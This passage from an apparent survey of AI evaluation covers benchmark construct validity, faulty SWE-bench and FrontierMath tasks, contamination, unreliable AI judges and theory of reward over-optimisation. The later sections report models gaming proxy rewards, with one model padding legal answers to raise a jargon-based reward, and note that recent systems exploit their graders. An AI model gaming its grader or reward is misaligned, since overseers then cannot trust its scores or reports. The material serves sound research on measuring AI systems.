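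*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends starting from a theory of which abilities should correlate. For example, the theory might predict that reasoning scores rise with working memory but not with social intelligence. Without such a theory, it is hard to tell whether a correlation counts for or against a benchmark.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

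Bean and colleagues also report a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers relied entirely on data that was easy to get, a practice called *convenience sampling*, in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

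Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, though a suggestion by the authors that their design captured what users want was enough to count. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but in their detailed counts only 23 benchmarks did. The rest appear to be 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves.

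The review has limits. Bean and colleagues searched six leading conferences for papers with "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. They then used a small language model to discard about three quarters of the 2,189 results before experts read the rest. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the review misses the past two years. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

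The reviewers did not always agree, either. Two of them independently coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was far lower on some items: 0.073 on whether a paper defined its phenomenon, 0.122 on the sampling method and 0.146 on how realistic the tasks were. The 78.2% is therefore uncertain. Still, if two experts can't agree on whether a paper contains a definition, its readers probably can't be sure what the benchmark measures. The review also records only what authors wrote down, and a benchmark may be good even if its paper doesn't justify it.

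*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond the design of individual benchmarks and gathers about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024. One describes a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Another compares clinical benchmarks with what medical staff said they wanted from AI and finds no benchmarks for the tasks they requested most urgently.

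Eriksson and colleagues also describe how a benchmark can become a standard by accident, because it appeared alongside a model that became popular. Researchers then have to report results on it to get published, whether or not it suits their work. Since the team set out to collect criticism, its review can't show how common these faults are, but it makes a good case that policymakers should not rely mainly on benchmarks for assurance about AI systems.

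### Redesigning a weak benchmark

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations based on their findings. To illustrate them, suppose the coding team wants to know whether its assistant "understands code". An engineer copies 300 multiple-choice questions from a programming quiz website. The assistant must answer in JSON, a strict data format, and the team reports the percentage of exact matches.

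The team should start by defining the phenomenon it wants to measure. "Understanding code" is too broad, so the team narrows it to naming the function that contains a fault, given a bug report and an unfamiliar program. Repairing the fault is not part of the definition. The team should then make sure that the benchmark measures only this ability. If answers had to be in JSON, an assistant that found the right function but left out a bracket would fail, so the team accepts answers in plain text and checks by hand that its scoring program reads them correctly.

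The quiz questions are mostly trivia about programming languages, because that is what the website had. To get a representative set of tasks, the team lists the bugs its customers reported over the past year and draws a random sample for each programming language. It words some of the reports in two or three ways, since models can be sensitive to phrasing. It also keeps 50 of the old questions for comparison with earlier versions. Bean and colleagues advise caution about reused material, so the team states where these questions came from and reports their scores separately. To prepare for contamination, the team checks whether any of the code has been public and holds back a third of the bugs for later tests.

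Once the results come in, the team reports a margin of error and explains why the number of tasks is sufficient. If its experts disagree about which function is at fault, it records the disagreement instead of forcing a single answer. It then does an error analysis by reading the failures and sorting them by cause. If most involve large programs that the harness cut short, the score depends heavily on the harness, and the team has to revise the benchmark.

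The last recommendation is to justify the construct validity of the whole design. The team writes down why finding the faulty function matters to users, how the tasks and metric follow from the definition, and what the benchmark leaves out. The team expects assistants that locate faults well to repair more real bugs, but this assumption is untested.

All this could easily take weeks, compared with an afternoon for the quiz. Bean and colleagues accept that few benchmarks will satisfy every item on their checklist. They ask benchmark makers to publish the checklist anyway and give a reason for each item they skipped.

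### Borrowing from the social sciences

Wallach and colleagues want AI researchers to treat evaluation as a problem of social-science measurement. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract and disputed concepts such as democracy and media bias. Researchers using this approach start with a loose concept and narrow it to an explicit definition that names the observable signs they will count. They then build an instrument to count those signs and check its validity before relying on the results.

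AI researchers often go straight from a loose concept to a way of measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping, relied on paid online workers who had only a general definition. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype, and they may have disagreed. A precise written definition would also have given people who can't read code something to challenge. Wallach and colleagues imagine a team that measures demeaning text by looking for a list of language patterns. A disabled person who read the list might notice that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

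Salaudeen and colleagues put more weight on the final claim drawn from a benchmark's results. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, the science questions in GPQA give good support to the claim that a model can answer expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about scientific questions in general would need further evidence, such as a comparison with real graduate examinations, which GPQA's makers did not provide. A claim about general reasoning ability would also need evidence that the questions test more than memorised knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies this approach to safety, in evaluations of properties such as situational awareness.

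A practical objection to this approach, which Wallach et al. report hearing from colleagues, is that rough benchmarks have worked. The history of machine learning partly supports this. The ranking of models on ImageNet held up on new photographs, even though the benchmark wasn't designed this way. Salaudeen et al. concede that methods which raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks.

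Full validation is also slow. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that some evaluations already take weeks or months, while companies release new models continuously. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws 730 recommended practices from 52 studies, far more than most teams could follow. Psychologists are still improving intelligence tests after more than a century. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet explicitly mapped how the abilities of AI systems relate to one another.

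Wallach and colleagues reply that evaluations which "kind of work" are no longer good enough, because people now use these systems in so many real settings. They admit that changing the field's habits will take a lot of work, and they do not promise that better measurement will produce better systems. Their argument is strongest where a mistake could do serious harm. ImageNet's record is a good reason to use a rough benchmark to choose between two versions of a model, but it gives much less reason to trust one under the European Union's AI Act, which lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risks. A benchmark could rank models consistently and still measure the wrong thing. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore recommend matching the standard of evidence to the harm that a false claim could cause.

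Some validation is also fairly quick. Desai and colleagues found the problem with BBQ by running existing benchmarks on existing models, and a large developer could have done the same before presenting its BBQ score as a measure of bias.

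## Faulty tasks and graders

A benchmark can test the right ability and still mark answers wrongly. A *false fail*, where the grader rejects a correct answer, lowers the score, and a *false pass*, where it accepts a wrong one, raises it. The final score doesn't show how many of each occurred. Both errors are well documented in the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

### From bug report to task

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A user who finds a bug opens an *issue* that describes it. A programmer with a fix then submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that often includes new tests. SWE-bench is built from issues in open-source Python projects and the pull requests that resolved them.

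Grading works much as it does on the coding team's benchmark, with tests that fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model never sees these tests and must also pass a second set. Those tests pass both before and after the original fix, so they catch changes that break something else.

Building a benchmark this way takes little work, because programmers had already written the issues, fixes and tests for their own purposes. But they wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after discussing it at length. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that the library ignored an option called "copy". The test checks for a warning that the option is going out of use, in the exact words that the programmers agreed on in the pull request, so a model that only made the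 option work would fail.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

In 2024 OpenAI recruited 93 professional developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or more from any one developer disqualified the task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many of the most time-consuming tasks as it could, drew the rest at random, and published the resulting 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August.

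The clean-up raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2%. This may be partly because the remaining tasks were easier. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as you would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

The ratings covered only false fails. Developers could mention in a comment that a test was easy to game, but OpenAI did not ask them to rate this. Two manual studies summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) suggest that this omission mattered. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 assistant were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. At that rate, a model with a score of 80% would have correctly solved about 74% of the tasks, and project maintainers might still reject some of those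 patches for other reasons.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

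The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a *narrow test*, which accepts only one way of building the fix even though the issue does not specify it. One such task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers declared for their variables. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the tests stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

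A further 18.8% of the audited tasks had *wide tests*, which check for behaviour that the task description leaves out. In one example, from the symbolic mathematics library sympy, a pull request fixed three separate problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the audited tasks had miscellaneous faults.

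These percentages apply only to the tasks that o3 found hard. It reliably solved the other 362, so their tests can be passed, though some may be too lenient. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound task but could not guess unstated requirements would therefore score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The top-scoring model may have had more room to improve than that gap suggests, because some of its passes may have been on faulty tasks.

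### Remembered fixes

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then looked for *contamination*, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. For each task, it had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. GPT-5 could see the original fix, so another model checked that its questions didn't reveal too much. All three tested models sometimes reproduced the fix or details of the task description word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when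 given only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI goes further and concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model has seen. But it does not report how many tasks each model remembered, or how far scores would fall without them, so the size of the effect is unknown. Faulty tests probably increase it. A model can solve a sound task by working out its own fix, but if the test requires an unstated function name, it is very hard to pass without having seen the original fix. Most of the remaining failures at the top of the leaderboard were on such tasks, so memory could easily determine which model came first.

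OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks.

### Scores above the share of sound tasks

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that the recommendation lasted five months. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited those tasks too.

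OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for 731 tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number may be higher. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

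If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks (66%) were sound, yet the best model passed 80.3%, or about 587. Even if it passed every sound task, it would also have passed about 105 broken ones.

This is possible because a model may still pass a broken task. Some tasks had *low-coverage tests*, which check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. If the model passed all of those, it would still be 36 tasks short. To pass the rest, it would have to meet requirements that the tasks did not state, either by guessing them from the style of the surrounding code or by remembering the original fix. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro in February, though it was rarer than in SWE-bench Verified and no model reproduced a complete fix. The agent-assisted review gives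 smaller numbers but leads to the same conclusion.

So the best model's true ability could be higher or lower than 80.3% suggests. Measuring it would require scoring the model again on the sound tasks alone. Outsiders can't do this because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published the findings of its 2026 audits but not the labels for individual tasks. In 2024, it released all its annotations.

OpenAI also sells coding models and competes on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. The audits are more credible because they include findings that embarrass the company, such as the contamination of its own model and a recommendation it had to retract. Still, an independent team with the task labels could check the result directly. Ganhotra wants developers to publish such evidence alongside their scores as an audit trail.

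### Errors in FrontierMath's answers

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, avoids some of these difficulties because it grades answers rather than code. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, such as a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is correct. This leaves little room for dispute about style, but the score depends heavily on whether the problem and the stored answer are right.

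In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, after a human review. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the 50 original problems had errors. If each of those errors caused the grader to reject the right answer, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on that tier.

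Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so even careful reviewers can miss many errors. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that the correction raised scores for all models but left the rankings mostly unchanged. Similarly, the rankings of models on ImageNet were more reliable than their scores. When a stored answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem loses a point, so the error distorts scores more than rankings.

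The exception would be a model that had learned the stored answers, including the mistakes. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50. Access to the solutions does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but it gives rivals a reason to care about the 50 that OpenAI cannot see.

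### AI judges that pass bad answers

Developers can't determine whether a written proof is sound by running a test suite or comparing it with a stored answer. Because experts are slow and expensive, developers often have work like this graded by an *AI judge*, a second model with grading instructions.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such judges with human experts. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts with advanced training in mathematics or theoretical computer science spent over 1,000 hours grading them. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that agreed most closely with the experts across subjects, passed 38.0% of the proofs they failed, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Some of the failed proofs were near misses, because the pass mark was 0.9 out of 1 and an expert could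 give 0.75 to a mostly sound proof with a gap.

A judge can also reach a reasonable overall pass rate because its errors cancel out. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' 67.7%, yet it passed 39.6% of the bad proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones. Stricter instructions made little difference when Gonzalez and colleagues tried them on GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' under the ordinary grading guide and 0.67 under a more demanding one.

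Weak judges also fail correct answers. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compares how Omni-Judge, the judge that came with the benchmark, and GPT-5 mini graded the same answers to 4,181 Olympiad-level problems. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. In 14 of these, the problem or the stored answer was itself at fault, and in the rest they found Omni-Judge wrong 96.4% of the time. It had usually misjudged whether two differently written answers were equivalent. In one case, it rejected a correct fraction because the stored answer was in a different form.

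The choice of judge also changed which model came first. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another 3.9 points higher.

If a judge's error rates are known, there is a standard way to correct for them. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The share that the judge accepts is then, on average,

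*p* = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. A model whose true score is 20% then appears to score 42%, and one whose true score is 90% appears to score 84%. A real gain from 50% to 60% appears as a gain from 60% to 66%. The formula θ = (*p* − 0.3)/0.6 recovers the true score θ from the apparent score *p*.

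The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model it grades. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this by asking three AI judges whether patches from 35 coding agents had solved 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The judges read the issue and the patch, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. The more capable the agent, the more of its failed patches the judges accepted, even when Li compared agents on the same task.

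Suppose the coding team's old and new versions both solve 50% of the tasks, but the new version's failures are more convincing, so the judge accepts 36% of its failures instead of 30%. The raw scores are 60% and 63%, a false gain of 3 points. If the team corrects both scores with the old error rates, the false gain grows to 5 points, because the formula divides the difference by 0.6. Li found the same effect on a larger scale. Correcting with the previous version's error rates raised the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 points to 19.5, partly because the division also magnifies sampling noise.

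Faulty tests complicate Li's result because he used SWE-bench's own tests to decide which patches had failed. Strong agents may more often write correct patches that narrow tests reject, and a judge would be right to accept them. Li treats the tests as a reference standard rather than the truth, and says an independent human review of the patches is still to come.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) argues that false passes are more dangerous than false fails, because a false pass can put a broken agent into service while a false fail only leads to a retry. That is reasonable when deciding whether to release an agent, but false fails can be just as misleading when tracking progress, as GPT-4o's doubled score on SWE-bench Verified showed.

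Li recommends that people check a sample of both versions' current outputs when making decisions about new versions, instead of relying on the judge alone or on old error rates. The judge saves little of that work, since adding its verdicts to 80 hand-checked tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

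## Why optimising a proxy can lower the goal

An AI judge can grade most answers correctly and still be a poor target. Picking the highest-scoring answers from a large number also picks some that the judge overrated, because an undeserved high score looks the same as a deserved one. This often does little harm, but in some conditions further optimisation makes the answers worse while their scores keep rising.

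### Four ways a metric and its goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant name four mechanisms, which often occur together. The simplest, *regressional*, affects every inexact metric. Such a metric equals the goal plus some error, so a very high score usually reflects both real quality and luck. If the coding team generates many patches for a bug and keeps the one its AI judge rates highest, that patch is probably good, but not as good as its rating suggests.

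In the *extremal* variant, the metric tracks the goal only within the range where people have observed both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example with a *reward model*, a model trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Training then pushes the language model towards answers far longer than any in the comparisons, where extra length no longer helps.

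The *causal* variant can also occur at ordinary lengths. Long answers may be better because their writers had more to say, in which case the extra information causes both the length and the quality. A model that pads its answers adds length without information, which breaks the correlation between length and quality.

The *adversarial* variant involves someone with different aims. For example, the makers of a benchmark want to compare models, but a company may train on the benchmark's tasks because it wants a good launch. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. An AI system could also be the adversary, by manipulating its grader. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but more recent systems exploit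 their graders.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

The regressional case is easy to calculate. Suppose the team generates 1,000 patches whose true quality G is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's error E has the same distribution and is independent of G, and the score is M = G + E.

The variance of M is 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning patch scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

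To find how much of this is quality, the team can use a formula that Gao and colleagues give for independent, normally distributed error. With both means at zero, it reduces to

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)).

The two variances are equal here, so half of the winning patch's score is quality and half is luck. Its true quality is about 2.3, which is still far better than average, but the metric overstates the gain by a factor of two. A perfect judge would have found a patch with a quality of 3.24.

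With a much worse judge, whose error variance is 9, the winner would score about 10.2 and have a true quality of 1.0, which is still better than choosing at random. With the original judge, increasing the number of patches to a million raises the winner's score to about 6.9 and its true quality to 3.4. Under these assumptions, the goal always rises with the metric, though more slowly, so if the goal falls, at least one assumption must be wrong.

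### Qualities the metric leaves out

The calculation treats the judge's error as random noise. But a metric may leave out something people care about, and the optimiser may be able to raise the score by sacrificing it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

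Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. This uses the whole budget (1² + 1² + 7² + 7² = 100) and gives a utility of 16. As the system raises the first two, it has to lower the others. Utility peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, is only 10 at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The proxy is then at its maximum of 14.1. Utility is also 14.1, lower than at the start.

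Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be much greater. Their theorem assumes that utility rises with every attribute, that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and that all attributes compete for the same limited resources. It also assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad, and that the optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go. Under these conditions, optimising a proxy that omits at least one attribute will eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any optimisation algorithm.

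Diminishing returns can satisfy the assumption about large changes. The first gains in revenue may be worth the loss of diversity, but each further gain is worth less. The condition that an omitted attribute can fall very far is harder to meet. On the example platform, utility falls no lower than 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Many real qualities have a floor too, so the theorem is better evidence that utility falls than of how far it falls.

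*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows a similar trade-off in a language model. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with a reward for sounding like a lawyer. The reward depended on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, but not on correctness. The model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions with known answers fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

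The model had mostly stopped answering. Each response had to end with a line stating yes or no, but the share with a proper answer line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The harness cut every response off at 256 tokens (word fragments), while the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. Responses therefore grew until they filled the available space, leaving no room for the answer line, which the reward did not measure.

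Of the about 35 questions the model answered, it got 65.7% right, compared with 55.6% before training. That is too few answers to show whether its legal reasoning changed. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of space, and they suggest testing it again with a higher limit. The reward was deliberately crude, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how more careful rewards would affect the model.

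### Rare, enormous errors

The normal distribution also makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when such errors are more common. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

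Suppose a developer accepts only answers whose reward exceeds some threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. According to one theorem, the average utility of the accepted answers then returns to the average of all answers if the error is independent of utility and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above), and utility has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. This happens because almost every answer that passes a very high threshold does so through an enormous error. The developer loses everything that milder selection had gained, but ends up no worse off than at the start. If the error is still independent but has a light enough tail, and utility has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases average utility without limit.

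Developers often try to contain such errors by keeping the trained model close to the one they started with. They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL = Σ P(*y*) log(P(*y*)/Q(*y*)),

where Q(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* and P(*y*) is the trained model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. Always picking the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19, using natural logarithms.

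Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a text that the grader mistakenly scores at a million. A trained model that writes such a text once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.013, far less than picking the better of two answers would produce. This doesn't work when rewards are light-tailed, because extreme rewards are then so rare that making them common adds more divergence than the gain in reward can offset.

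The proof for language models assumes that the reward has a finite mean and depends only on the finished text. It does not require the error to be independent of utility. But it shows only that such models exist, so training may never find one.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for random text and for text from a language model mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so heavier tails may exist.

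Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results either, because the error may depend on the quality of the answer. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the grader errs only on middling answers, and its errors average zero at every level of quality. Strict selection then favours middling answers whose scores are too high by chance over excellent answers with accurate scores, so the selected answers are still middling. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

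### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy *hackable* if one *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no two policies differ in this way, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

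For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

But the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, while the owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the policy that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to the owner.

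The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It applies to environments with a finite number of situations and actions, where every situation is reachable and the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It also requires a set of policies whose probabilities can all vary slightly in any direction. In such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are a proxy that rates every policy the same, which is useless, and a true reward that rates every policy the same. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

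Their second theorem is more encouraging. For any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor identical in its ranking to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs an extra condition, which rules out sets of policies whose patterns of behaviour all lie along a single line. A team choosing between thirty finished versions has a finite set of policies, but training that can adjust probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts is much closer to the situation in the first theorem.

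Calling a proxy "hackable" is a weak criticism, though. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. For example, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, because that policy would score higher on the true reward. A dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover such a policy.

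*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical definition. If a proxy correlates with the true reward under a starting policy, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. This definition excludes harmless differences between how the proxy and the true reward rank policies, but it also excludes a policy that has lost most of its earlier gains in true reward and still earns slightly more than the starting policy.

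### Over-optimisation in the laboratory

To find out how far developers can optimise against a real reward model, researchers need to measure true quality at many points during optimisation. Paying people for that many judgements is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model (6 billion parameters), which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth.

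Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score pairs of answers from a language model, and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They produced 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

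One method was *best-of-n selection*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The KL divergence for this method is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues define *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and found that the gold reward follows

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the gold reward using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

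With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve rises from zero at a slowing rate, peaks at 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score when *d* is 2.5, and returns to zero when *d* is 5.

| *d* | Answers to choose from (approximate) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

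The proxy score rises throughout this curve. The gold reward starts falling at *d* = 2.5, but by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking would begin only beyond *d* = 5.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a different formula, R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), with its own values of α and β. It peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection for the same gain, and both the improvement and the decline happened at greater distances from it. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

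"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Regressional error explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy even at first, but not why it later falls. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal error, which arises as the language model moves away from the kinds of answer the proxy was trained on.

### The effects of size and data

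Larger proxy models reached higher peaks and were less prone to over-optimisation. The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for different sizes.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many gave a substantial improvement.

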